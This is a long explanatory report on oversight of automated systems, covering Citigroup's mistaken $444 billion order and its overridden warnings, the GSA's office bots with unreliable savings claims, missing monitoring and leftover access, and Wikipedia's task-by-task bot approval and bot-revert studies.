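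Heath Tarbert, the CFTC's chairman, argued that Regulation AT would have locked in a list of controls drawn up in 2015, although futures volumes had since grown by more than half. He thought exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator did and had good reasons to keep their markets running. He also said principles-based regulation would not be lenient, because the CFTC could still punish an exchange whose controls were unreasonable.

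Commissioner Rostin Behnam replied that the principles required almost nothing new of exchanges, since the proposal itself described most or all of the risks as already under control. He also feared that the agency could stretch the meaning of "market disruption" after an accident, because the proposal did not define it. In the autumn of 2019, he noted, message traffic in one futures market reportedly rose tenfold, and the exchange tightened its penalties only afterwards. He thought a required limit on messages could have prevented the surge. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, he complained that the final version differed from the proposal by a single word.

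Who has to act matters as much as the level of detail. An exchange cannot tell that a trader meant to sell less, and it never sees the total of a huge order that an algorithm feeds into the market in small pieces. On 2 May 2022, only Citigroup could have seen the full $444 billion.

But exchanges do catch some mistakes. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a second decision against Citigroup by the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, describes one that an exchange caught in May 2021. Citigroup was sending the exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share. A software bug had switched off Citigroup's own check for duplicates, and its systems generated more than a million orders before staff stopped them.

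### The wrong box

May 2 was a public holiday in Britain, but many other European markets were open. A client had asked Citigroup to sell futures on a world share index, and a trader wanted to offset part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. A tool for calculating the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order system.

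PTE accepted either a value in dollars or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so PTE created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the size in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price. But the price feed was down, so PTE used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the sale the trader had intended. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

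| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked in PTE | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the next system (closed markets or missing data) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Reached the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader canceled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

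The algorithm worked as Citigroup expected. It was designed to spread the sale over the day in line with each share's usual trading volume, so in just under 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of what it had received. A faster program could have done far more damage. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Both notices say only that the fall coincided with the sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

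### Hard blocks and soft blocks

PTE had two kinds of control. A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block displays a warning, but the trader can dismiss it and continue. ESMA adds that a block that a trader or trading desk can override is not a hard block.

On 2 May PTE had hard blocks for any single share order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but only a soft block, at $100 million, for the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total since May 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion, which would have canceled the entire basket. The firm did not extend that block to London until 13 May, eleven days after the incident.

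A $4 billion limit is almost 70 times the size of the intended sale. If the trader had typed one extra zero in the correct box, the order would have been for $580 million and the new hard block would not have stopped it. Citigroup could not just lower the limit to $100 million, because the client's trade that morning had created an exposure of about $1 billion, and a desk that handles such trades may have good reason to sell several hundred million dollars of shares. A firm therefore depends on warnings to catch mistaken orders that are larger than usual but below the hard limit.

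### 711 warnings in one box

At 08:56, PTE displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up box, 65 for hard blocks and the rest for soft ones. The box showed 18 lines at a time. At two seconds a line, reading them all would have taken nearly 24 minutes. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down, which the box allowed.

Most of the lines concerned individual stocks, although the mistake was in the size of the whole basket. The warning about the total was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount because of the missing prices. It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("Wave notional" was Citigroup's term for the total value of a basket). A single line at the top showing that the order was 4,440 times the warning limit would have been much harder to miss.

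Traders on the desk were also used to seeing this box. After a smaller error in November 2020, one of them said that it often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. People who often see a warning and are nearly always right to dismiss it will probably also dismiss it when it matters. Users of language-model agents may see approval prompts frequently too. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors had found that nobody checked whether traders' overrides in PTE were appropriate. Such checks might have revealed that the warnings were no longer effective.

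Poor display was only part of the problem. After the first box, PTE showed a short final confirmation that gave the total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Perhaps the trader had already seen the expected 58,000,000 and stopped reading. A clearer warning would have made the trader more likely to catch the error, but a hard block would still have been necessary.

ESMA now recommends requiring traders to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. Retyping 58,000,000 as the number of units would repeat the mistake, but a trader who had to type the total value in dollars might notice that it was wrong. Citigroup could also have set PTE to reject any basket whose total it could not calculate.

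### Alerts that nobody acted on

The team that normally monitored the trading desks' orders was on scheduled leave, and at 08:48 had handed over to a desk that usually looked after outside clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million within six seconds and did not escalate them. As the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out why. They did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup's own order.

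A second monitoring team should have received 234 suspension alerts, but its software filtered out 226 of them. The team emailed the first desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the order had ended, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07, when a risk display showed a position of minus $800 million, growing quickly, instead of the roughly plus $1.1 billion the trader expected. It took several attempts to cancel the order, which stopped at 09:10:30.

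An automatic control that suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived could have reduced the damage further. In March 2020 staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices swing more, and nobody reviewed the threshold for the next two years. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders. Citigroup returned the threshold to 5% four days later.

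### The fines

The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, described the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which had repeatedly criticized Citigroup's trading controls since 2018, treated the incident as part of a longer failure. From January 2020 to February 2021, traders changed a size limit in one price-quoting system about 985 times without the approval that firm policy required, and did not know they needed it. Citigroup also tested its systems separately and never followed an order from one to the next, so it could easily miss faults such as a missing price. The PRA did accept that Citigroup had fixed a large majority of the problems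 its auditors and compliance staff had reported.

### What firms still do badly

Supervisors have since found that most firms have the required controls but often manage them poorly. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade limits on orders, and their annual self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018.

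But some firms had out-of-date policies or had not recorded who was responsible for a control. At some, the compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the people who ran them. Some tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, and some that bought algorithms from outside poorly understood how the supplier had developed them. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA required two firms to attest that they would make progress. Ten firms are a small sample, and the findings don't show how common these problems are at large banks like Citigroup.

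The EU's regulators ran their own review of firms' trading limits in 2024, prompted by the fall in share prices on 2 May 2022. ESMA reported that most firms had limits in place but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". In its guidance of February 2026, ESMA tells firms not to let traders get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones. It says firms should check the original order, each smaller order and the running total. Knight's router lacked an adequate check on the running total in 2012. ESMA also wants firms to count how often each limit takes effect, which would help them find warnings that traders routinely dismiss.

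### Have the rules fallen behind?

In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, Azzutti, a law lecturer at the University of Glasgow, argues that financial regulation has always lagged behind trading technology and that the gap is now at its widest, about a decade after the last major EU reform. Azzutti also finds that the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are more detailed than those in Article 17(2) of MiFID II. The act does not currently classify AI trading systems as high-risk.

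The Citigroup case gives this view little support. The rules already required effective limits, and Citigroup had used the right one in New York for nine years. A cap on an order's value works the same way whether a person, a simple formula or a neural network produced the order. Tarbert's worry that a detailed list would soon be out of date has not come true for RTS 6, since ESMA still asks for the same five kinds of limit. These limits have probably lasted because they restrict what leaves the firm and do not depend on how the software reached its decision.

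Azzutti's argument is stronger for the duties to test and understand an algorithm. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and some lacked it even before their firms adopted more complex models. Retraining can also change a machine-learning system's behavior without anyone rewriting a rule. ESMA suggests that firms consider new tests after retraining, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. But neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically mentions AI, and ESMA's guidance is not binding.

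## The US General Services Administration's office bots: savings claims and leftover access

EU and British rules specify which kinds of control trading firms' algorithms need, but organizations that use robotic process automation (RPA) bots for clerical work mostly write their own rules. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and buys goods and services for other agencies, issued its first security policy for bots in March 2019. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) found that GSA had not followed several parts of the policy, and that managers then deleted or weakened those parts instead of complying.

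This case is on record because inspectors general, the independent auditors attached to US federal agencies, examined what the bots saved and how GSA supervised them. Unlike the losses at Knight and Citigroup, it involves no known accident.

### How an office bot works

Suppose a clerk spends every morning copying invoice details from emailed spreadsheets into an accounting program. To automate the job, a developer records the clerk's steps or lists them in order. For each step, the RPA software stores an action, such as typing or clicking, and a way to find the right box or button. It may find the box or button by its internal name in the accounting program, the label beside it, or its position on the screen. The finished bot opens a spreadsheet, copies a row into the accounting form, clicks "Save" and moves on to the next row. The developer also has to write a rule for each exception, such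 as an invoice without a date.

GSA's *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2023), a revised version of the bot policy, describes two ways to run a bot. An attended bot works alongside an employee, called its custodian, who starts it when needed. It logs in as the custodian, using passwords from Windows' built-in password store, which any other program running under the custodian's account can read. An unattended bot runs on a server, where a control program starts it on a schedule. It has its own service account, and a separate security product stores the password and changes it often. Only unattended bots are fully always-on, but GSA's policy covers both.

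GSA treats bots as regular users of its network. An attended bot can therefore open anything its custodian can, and system records normally list the bot's actions under the custodian's name. An unattended bot can have narrower access, but GSA's policy lets several bots that need the same permissions share an account, which weakens accountability as any group account does.

The bot follows its steps without understanding what an invoice is. It may stop with an error if the accounting program's supplier renames a box, and an expired password or an unexpected pop-up can also stop it. If a different box now occupies the old position, the bot may enter hundreds of amounts in the wrong place before anyone checks.

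### Why the bots spread, and where they stalled

The main attraction of RPA was that it left old systems unchanged. Connecting two programs directly usually requires changing at least one of them, which can take months, or may be impossible if nobody maintains the program any more. RPA tools work with existing applications by mimicking a user, according to *Robotic Process Automation in Federal Agencies*, a paper from the CIO Council, the US government's forum of chief information officers. The tools were also fairly easy to learn. The *RPA Playbook*, a guide from the Federal RPA Community of Practice, a network of federal staff who work with bots, classes RPA as off-the-shelf software that needs little or no programming.

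A finance or customer service department could therefore often build a bot within weeks, without waiting for the IT department. It could also start without advice from the people who manage accounts and security.

*Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) is one of the best-known early company studies. Back-office managers at O2, a British mobile phone company, began a trial in 2010 with two simple processes, including the SIM swap, in which a customer gets a new SIM card but keeps the old number. By April 2015 the company had more than 160 bots handling 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month. O2 estimated its three-year return on investment at 650% or more. This is the company's own figure, and researchers tend to write up successes, so O2's results show what was possible but may not be typical.

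The evidence that other companies struggled comes largely from consultancies that sold help with RPA. In 2016 Ernst & Young wrote that it had seen 30% to 50% of initial RPA projects fail, but it based this on its consultants' experience, not a published sample. In a later Deloitte survey, only 3% of organizations had reached 50 or more bots. Both firms had an interest in presenting RPA as valuable but hard to do without advice.

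Still, growth is likely to slow. Departments automate the simplest and most frequent tasks first, so each later bot tends to save less time and need more rules for exceptions. Maintenance also grows. If 50 bots use the same accounting program, one redesign of its main screen can break them all, and somebody has to repair and retest each one.

### The federal push for bots

In August 2018, Mick Mulvaney, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, sent agency heads a memorandum titled *Shifting From Low-Value to High-Value Work* (Mulvaney, 2018). He told the 24 largest agencies to cut unnecessary administrative work and suggested RPA as one of several ways to do so, but did not require them to build bots. He also asked agencies to report their progress twice a year, where feasible in hours of staff time moved to more valuable work. An agency with bots could easily estimate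 those hours from how long each task had taken by hand.

In Bloomberg Tax's *That Letter From the IRS?* (2018), one early skeptic complained that every vendor made the technology sound effortless when it was complicated.

GSA had begun its own program that January, after talking to staff at NASA, which had the government's first RPA applications. In 2019 it set up the Federal RPA Community of Practice to help other agencies adopt bots faster. According to the 2024 audit, this network had grown to more than 1,400 members across over 100 departments and agencies. GSA's chief financial officer, Gerard Badorrek, sponsored the network, and his office built the bots for most of GSA.

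The number of federal bots more than doubled each year, from 219 in 2019 to 460 in 2020 and about 1,000 in 2021. ExecutiveGov reported the first two figures. The third comes from *The State of Federal RPA* (2021), a survey of agencies' own estimates by the Federal RPA Community of Practice. Agencies claimed that their bots freed about 1.5 million hours of work a year. Growth was uneven, and 20 of the 49 programs had five bots or fewer. Many of these programs were new, so their small size does not mean that they had failed.

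Security had lagged in most of the programs. In 37 of the 49, bots used employees' logins or none at all, which the survey described as less secure than giving bots their own accounts. The survey also scored each program's maturity out of 100, with up to 30 points for the number of bots and 20 for the hours they saved, but only up to 10 for the approach to security and technology and 5 for being ready for an audit. An agency could therefore raise its score more by adding 50 bots than by better supervising the ones it had.

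Agencies also had a financial reason to supervise bots less. Federal News Network reported that bots were saving only a fraction of what they could because many ran for just eight hours a day, while an employee was there to watch them. Unattended bots could run around the clock.

### How many hours did the bots save?

In its 2020 financial report, GSA said that more than 70 bots allowed it to "reclaim more than 240,000 work hours every year". That is about 3,400 hours per bot, the same average GSA's program manager gave in GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *GSA’s RPA Success Story Provides a Template for Widespread Agency Adoption*. The program's target was 2,000 hours per bot, roughly one employee's working year. If the claim was right, the bots did the work of about 120 people.

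GSA's inspector general reported in November 2023 that the claim was inaccurate and unreliable. GSA had not confirmed the hours saved with the people who used the bots. It also had not tracked what each bot cost, so it could not work out whether any of them saved money. The bots may still have saved a lot, but GSA had no sound basis for its figure.

The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (June 2026) concluded that the agency had taken appropriate action on both recommendations, which were to measure each bot's performance and track its development costs.

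Where auditors could calculate savings, the totals were much lower than agencies had reported. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) reported that 14 bots saved it 13,644 hours a year. Its inspector general found only seven distinct bots in use, saving 1,015 hours a year, according to Federal Times' *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023). That is an average of less than three hours a week per bot.

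The most detailed calculation concerns a bot at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Before awarding a contract, IRS staff must check that the supplier is eligible and has the money and ability to do the work. From May 2019, the bot could collect the evidence from several websites. The IRS estimated that it would save 2.5 hours per check and 11,250 hours a year. *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), compared the bot's usage records with 2,774 new contracts signed in roughly its first year.

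The auditors could link the bot to 1,096 of these contracts, a saving of 2,740 hours, or about a quarter of the estimate. Staff may have done the check by hand for another 1,618 contracts. All 224 contracting staff had received training, but managers had not required them to use the bot, saying they feared that an order would hurt morale.

Low use explains only part of the shortfall. If staff had used the bot for all the new contracts, it would have saved 6,935 hours, still far below 11,250.

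The costs were unclear too. At $120 an hour, the time saved in the first year was worth $328,800. A contractor had charged $376,450 to help build the bot, but the IRS paid this from another budget and did not count it among the RPA program's costs. The first year's savings did not cover even that charge, although savings in the second year might have made up the difference. The auditors also relied on the IRS's own figure of 2.5 hours per check and did not test whether the bot was as accurate as a person.

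| Agency | Hours claimed or expected per year | What auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | 240,000 from more than 70 bots | No reliable evidence for the figure |
| HUD | 13,644 from 14 bots | 1,015 from seven bots |
| IRS | 11,250 from one bot | 2,740 in the first year |

These errors matter for supervision as well as for budgets. An hour a week spent checking a bot seems trivial to managers who believe the bot saves 3,400 hours a year, but it uses up more than a third of the time saved if the real figure is 145 hours.

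### Monitoring that existed only in the policy

By December 2022 GSA had 119 active bots and had retired another 24. The security auditors compared GSA's practice with the March 2020 version of the bot policy, which required three kinds of monitoring.

The policy called for baseline monitoring, which records how a bot normally behaves and raises an alert if it reads, writes or moves more data than it should. GSA never developed the ability to do this. Custodians were supposed to check their bots' activity logs for errors every week, but GSA never gave them access to the logs. Staff were also supposed to review each bot's security and activities once a year before approving it for further use, but they did not complete these reviews.

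Baseline monitoring was probably the most serious omission. An alert could have exposed a faulty script or someone misusing the bot's login to copy data. Weekly log reviews protect less well against fast mistakes, since a bot can make thousands of wrong entries days before anyone reads the log. They could still catch a small error that a bot repeats every night.

The instruction to read the logs was impossible to follow, as the first custodian who tried would have found. It stayed in place for almost three years, which shows how little anyone had checked the policy against practice.

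### Security plans that left out the bots

Each major federal computer system has a security plan that describes who and what can connect to it, where its data goes, and how the agency protects it. Agencies have to mention bots in the plan because some protections were designed for human users. For example, many systems require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, and someone has to decide what an unattended bot should do instead.

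The auditors picked 20 active bots and examined the plans for the 16 systems that those bots used. None of the 16 plans described the bots' access as GSA's policy required. Seven did not mention bots at all, and ten failed to list and authorize the bots' accounts. The auditors did not choose the bots at random, so the results may not apply exactly to the other systems, but the sample covered 16 of the 21 systems that GSA's bots used.

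The problem arose partly because responsibility was split. Each system's owner maintains its security plan, while the RPA program's staff know which bots use which systems. The policy required the program's managers to make sure that owners updated their plans. The program's security staff said that this went beyond their responsibilities, resources and authority. Their authority was limited, since they could not rewrite another team's plan, but they could have sent each owner a list of the bots that logged in to its system and asked for confirmation that the plan included them. GSA's chief information security officer and the program's security manager later agreed that the program should track whether owners had updated their plans.

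### Access that outlived the bots

When GSA retired a bot, the bot's custodians and developers no longer needed access to it, or to the systems and data it had used unless their other work required it. GSA's general access policy allowed 14 days to tell account managers that someone no longer needed an account. The auditors used the same limit to judge whether GSA had removed access in time.

| People with access to the 24 retired bots | Number | Access removed within 14 days | Access remaining when the auditors checked |
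|---|---|---|---|
| Custodians | 56 | 1 | 8 |
| Developers | 13 | 0 | 13 |

Two custodians of a bot that had handled personal information, including social security numbers, kept their access for more than four months after it was retired. Seven custodians of another bot that handled similar data kept theirs for almost ten months. When the auditors pointed out the eight custodians who still had access, managers promptly removed it. The program's director said that GSA had not removed developers' access to any of the retired bots or the systems and data behind them. Those systems held financial records, confidential information about government purchases, and personal data.

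The leftover access belonged to people, because GSA turned its bots off but did not deal with the human accounts around them. The auditors did not report that any retired bot was still running or that anybody had misused the access. Knight, by contrast, left a retired program on a live server, where an order could start it.

Some of these people probably still had good reasons to use the same systems. A custodian might need the accounting program for other work, and a developer might maintain another bot that used it. GSA had no process for distinguishing those cases from the rest, so access continued.

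The program's director explained that nobody had considered how to retire bots when GSA set up the program. The oversight is understandable because leftover access, like the backup account's extra powers, didn't interfere with anyone's work, so nobody had a reason to complain.

Managers had also requested access removals through informal channels and kept no consistent documentation. For three custodians, they could not show that anyone had removed access. Some of the documents they produced contradicted one another, and others did not name the custodians.

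In June 2023, during the audit, managers created a process for removing custodians' access within 30 days. The auditors objected that this was longer than the 14 days in GSA's general policy. They also objected that the bot policy did not mention the new process, and that the process did not cover developers, whose access GSA had not removed at all.

### Deleting the requirements

The audit's central finding is that GSA removed security requirements from its policy after managers learned that the agency was breaking its own rules. The managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. In February 2023, about four months into the audit, GSA published a revised policy, approved by its chief information security officer, that dropped the baseline monitoring, the weekly log reviews and the full annual reviews.

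The same revision replaced the requirement to describe bots in system security plans with a list of "Suggested Actions". The program's security manager said that system staff should decide whether an update was necessary. According to the policy's version history, GSA had added the requirement in November 2019 and already loosened it once, four months later, by exempting "simple" bots, which raise none of the risks listed in a questionnaire.

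According to the version history, the 2023 revision clarified GSA's documentation requirements "to align to current practices", a much milder description than the auditors gave. GSA was not doing the reviews at the time, so in a sense the revision did align the requirements with its practice.

Traces of the old requirements remain in the revised text. It still has a section called "Bot Annual Review", but staff must mainly review the assessment of the bot's effect on privacy each year. The rest of a bot's security approval lasts until the authorization for the whole RPA platform expires. Developers of unattended bots must still record, where practical, the expected running time and the usual amount of data read and written. Baseline monitoring would use these figures, but the policy no longer requires anyone to compare them with what the bot does.

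Managers were right that a rule can be too demanding. Weekly reviews of 119 bots come to 6,188 reviews a year. At half an hour each, they would take about 3,100 hours, the work of one and a half full-time employees. That would have been little time compared with the 240,000 hours GSA claimed the bots were saving, but hard to justify for bots that saved as little as HUD's. Removing a weekly review that nobody could carry out made no immediate difference to security.

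Managers could instead have given custodians access to the logs, asked for monthly reviews, or limited the reviews to bots that handled sensitive data. Any of these would have required them to consider the original rule's purpose and other ways to achieve it. The auditors found no sign of such a comprehensive assessment. They concluded that GSA had made the changes in reaction to the audit, and that in some cases managers "chose to weaken controls rather than ensure that existing controls were followed".

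While the policy required weekly reviews, an auditor could compare it with what staff did and see that monitoring was missing. After GSA deleted that requirement, the same lack of monitoring would have passed a simple compliance check. Knight's compliance department made a related mistake when it listed the firm's existing controls without asking what else the router needed.

### GSA's reply

GSA agreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations but only partly with their finding. It objected most strongly to the statement, in the report's background section, that a bot could wrongly delete or overwrite thousands of records before GSA noticed. GSA replied that its controls made this "technically impossible", because bots could not delete or overwrite data unless somebody had programmed them to.

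The auditors answered GSA's objection by saying that they had described a general risk and had not made a finding about its bots. Their source was *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), by the Federal RPA Community of Practice, a network GSA had founded. The network warned that a single bot might process tens of thousands of transactions in one batch, so an error in its logic could do significant damage.

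GSA's answer addresses only part of the risk. A bot without a deletion step is unlikely to delete anything, but many office bots are built to change records. A bot that changes the right records today may change the wrong ones tomorrow if a column moves in the spreadsheet it reads. The bot's programming can't protect against this error because the programming is what has gone wrong, so any protection has to come from a separate control that limits how many records the bot can change.

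GSA defended deleting the rules, saying its updates ensured that bots operated securely, both at the start and over time. The auditors repeated that GSA had eliminated requirements as they brought each failure to managers' attention. GSA did agree to require again that security plans describe how bots use each system.

The agency also argued that its access policy required staff only to notify account managers within 14 days and set no deadline for removing access. The auditors' description of the policy supports this reading, so the count of 55 late removals may overstate how many times GSA violated the policy as written. But delays of four or ten months seem hard to justify under either reading, and GSA acknowledged that its practices should improve.

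FedScoop's *GSA risks exposing systems and data due to weaknesses with RPA program* quotes a statement in which GSA said it had to develop its security methods as the program grew because there was "no federal guidance". GSA added that it had avoided any security incidents related to RPA. The first claim is partly fair, since the Community of Practice's guides were advice, not official policy, and few agencies had run so many bots. But some of the failures had little to do with new technology. Federal standards already called for agencies to keep their security plans up to date and record changes to accounts, and GSA had its own policy on removing access. It had also prepared a handbook on bots' accounts that, as ExecutiveGov reported, recommended periodic checks of what each bot could access.

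The lack of known incidents is somewhat reassuring, since staff would probably have complained about large-scale damage to records. It is much weaker evidence that nobody had looked at data they should not have seen, because GSA was not doing the baseline monitoring and log reviews most likely to detect that.

### What was still open in 2026

Four of the seven recommendations remained open on 31 March 2026, more than a year and a half after the audit. GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026) shows that the agency first planned to finish all four by 31 July 2025 and later moved the date to 31 August 2026. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) also lists the four as unimplemented.

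| Recommendation | Status on 31 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess the whole bot policy, including its monitoring controls | Open |
| 2. Create oversight to enforce the policy and confirm that controls work | Open |
| 3. Require updated security plans as part of bot approval | No longer listed as open |
| 4. Review existing security plans for bots' access | Open |
| 5. Have system owners consider updating security controls when approving a bot | No longer listed as open |
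| 6. Review whether existing plans need different security controls | Open |
| 7. Create a full process for removing custodians' and developers' access | No longer listed as open |

The three recommendations that GSA had completed called for a written requirement or procedure, while the open ones called for examining the systems that bots were already using and making sure that staff followed the policy. This work takes longer, so some delay is understandable. But GSA had a written policy in 2020 too, and the main fault was that nobody enforced it. A new process for removing access could fail in the same way until the agency completes the second recommendation.

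As of 10 November 2026, the inspector general's list of *Audit Reports* included no follow-up review of the security audit. GSA may still have met its August deadline, because such reviews can come long after an agency finishes its corrections. The review of the savings audit appeared two and a half years after the original report.

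## Wikipedia's bots: approval task by task

Anyone can read every edit a bot has made to a Wikipedia article, and almost anyone can undo it, whereas GSA never gave its bots' custodians access to the activity logs. Volunteers have supervised Wikipedia's bots for more than two decades, and researchers who looked for serious problems found few.

Wikipedia bots are programs that edit through their own accounts, undoing vandalism, repairing links and updating notices on pages. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that bots made about 15% of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions in 2014, though they were usually less than 0.1% of users. In some small language editions, bots made more than half of the edits. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) counts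 6,522 current and former bot accounts across all languages.

The first bots ran without such supervision. In October 2002 a volunteer, Derek Ramsey, used one to turn US census data into more than 30,000 short articles on towns and cities, which enlarged the English edition by more than half. The new pages flooded the list of recent changes that volunteers used to check one another's work, and the arguments that followed helped produce the first rules for bots. The English edition has had a Bot Approvals Group in some form since 2004.

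Each language edition makes its own rules, and some welcomed mass-produced articles. Lsjbot, which began on the Swedish edition, had created 2.7 million articles by 2014, mostly on living things and places. On the English edition, anyone who wants to use a program to create articles on a large scale now needs approval. Editors never agreed on a definition of "large-scale", but nobody opposed a suggestion of more than 25 or 50 pages.

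### Getting a task approved

English Wikipedia's bot policy requires a separate account for each bot, with a name that makes clear it is automated. The bot's user page must identify its operator, who has to answer questions about the bot promptly and repair any damage it does. An operator who ignores complaints can lose approval for the bot.

Each approval covers one task, so an operator has to apply again before giving a bot a second one. A bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles, for example, needs new approval before it removes deleted images. In each request, the operator must state exactly what the bot will do and link to discussions showing that other editors want it done.

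A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a group of volunteers with experience of programming and bots, then usually allows a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and fixes any mistakes, and other editors can comment on the results. The group can approve the task, reject it or ask for a longer trial. It may skip the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks.

Addbot's removal of old language links in 2013 shows task-by-task approval on a large scale. Each article used to contain a hidden list of links to the same subject in other languages. Wikidata, a shared database, made those lists redundant. On 14 February, Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, applied to have it delete any links that Wikidata already held, the 32nd task he had proposed for the bot. The Bot Approvals Group discussed and approved it within two days, and Shoreland also sought approval from other language editions. In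 20 days in March, Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on the English edition without any major objection.

The policy also excludes some tasks. Unsupervised bots generally may not correct spelling or grammar, because a program can't reliably distinguish a mistake from a quotation or an unusual name. Editors make an exception for bots that undo vandalism, and accept some wrongly undone edits in return for speed. Geiger and Halfaker note earlier research on newcomers whose first contributions an anti-vandalism bot had removed. Another editor can restore the text, but the newcomer may already have left, which the page history does not show.

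### Limits, stop buttons and expiry

A bot should make no more than 20 edits a minute unless it has explicit approval to go faster. At that speed, it would make 900 edits in the 45 minutes that Knight's router ran out of control. Volunteers could check and reverse them in about a day. Trial bots, and approved bots doing non-urgent work, must also run slowly enough for people to review their edits.

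Many bots have a stop button on their user page that other editors can press. The policy recommends one in some circumstances but does not require one for every bot. If there is no button, or the operator doesn't respond, any administrator can block the account. Administrators are experienced editors with extra technical powers. The English edition had about 1,250 of them in 2017, so one is likely to be available when a bot malfunctions, even if its operator is asleep.

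Editors can also ask for a review of an approved task, which may result in approval being withdrawn or conditions being added. If neither a bot nor its operator has been active for two years, the bot loses its special rights after a week's notice and its approvals expire. GSA had no comparable rule for access left over from retired bots. Wikipedia's rule still lets an idle bot keep its rights as long as its operator remains active.

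Wikipedia restricts each bot to its approved task by policy, and administrators enforce the restriction by blocking accounts that break it. The software itself doesn't stop a bot approved to fix links from rewriting the article on France, whereas OpenSSH's monitor rejects any request that is not on its list.

Bots with administrators' powers, which can delete pages or block users, face stricter requirements. The operator must already be an administrator, show that the community wants the task done, and let reviewers see the code on request. The operator must also shut the bot down at the first sign of incorrect behavior.

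### Do the bots fight each other?

Tsvetkova and colleagues questioned how well this system worked. They collected the edits made to 13 language editions in Wikipedia's first ten years (2001 to 2010) and looked for reverts, in which one account undoes another's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. They treated systematic reverting as a sign of conflict.

On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times over the decade, while each person reverted other people an average of three times. Bots on the German edition reverted each other an average of 24 times, and those on the Portuguese edition 185 times. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years, typically with about a month between reverts. The researchers thought this probably happened because volunteers created bots individually and had no formal way to coordinate with other owners.

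These averages look worse than they are, because bots make far more edits than people. According to the paper, reverts were a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. Taha Yasseri, a co-author, told the Oxford Internet Institute that the results were surprising because Wikipedia's bots, unlike trading algorithms, do not compete and all have the same aim.

Geiger and Halfaker doubted that most of these reverts were conflicts. They collected 561,936 cases of one bot reverting another in articles across seven language editions between 2001 and 2016, and read individual cases to find out what the bots had been doing.

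One revert between bots involved Wikipedia's article on relations between Japan and the United States. Wikipedia uses redirects to send readers from alternative titles to the main article. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the article's title, so one redirect now led to another redirect. Within five hours, a bot named Xqbot pointed it straight at the new title. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. This appears in the data as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, but the disagreement was between the editors, over punctuation. Both bots were running the same code and updating the redirect to match the current title.

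The researchers then sorted the whole collection using more than 60 patterns that matched the short summaries bots leave with their edits, and checked random samples by hand. The reverts on the English edition broke down as follows.

| What the reverting bot was doing | Share of bot-bot reverts in English articles |
|---|---|
| Updating or removing links between languages | 49.4% |
| Fixing double redirects | 45.2% |
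| Other routine work, such as categories and page notices | 2.6% |
| Identified fights | 1.4% |
| Unclassified | 1.1% |
| Other edits with "revert" in the summary | 0.4% |

Geiger and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5% of bot-bot reverts across the seven editions were real conflicts, and at most 4%. Bot-bot reverts made up 0.5% to 1% of bots' edits to articles, so at most about one in 2,500 of those edits was part of a real conflict.

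The two papers also measured mutual reverting differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues combined each pair of bots' reverts across all articles, and found that in 46% of the English pairs, each bot had reverted the other at least once. Two bots that fix redirects can easily do this on unrelated pages. Geiger and Halfaker looked at one page at a time, and found that 93.9% of the reverts went unanswered on the same page.

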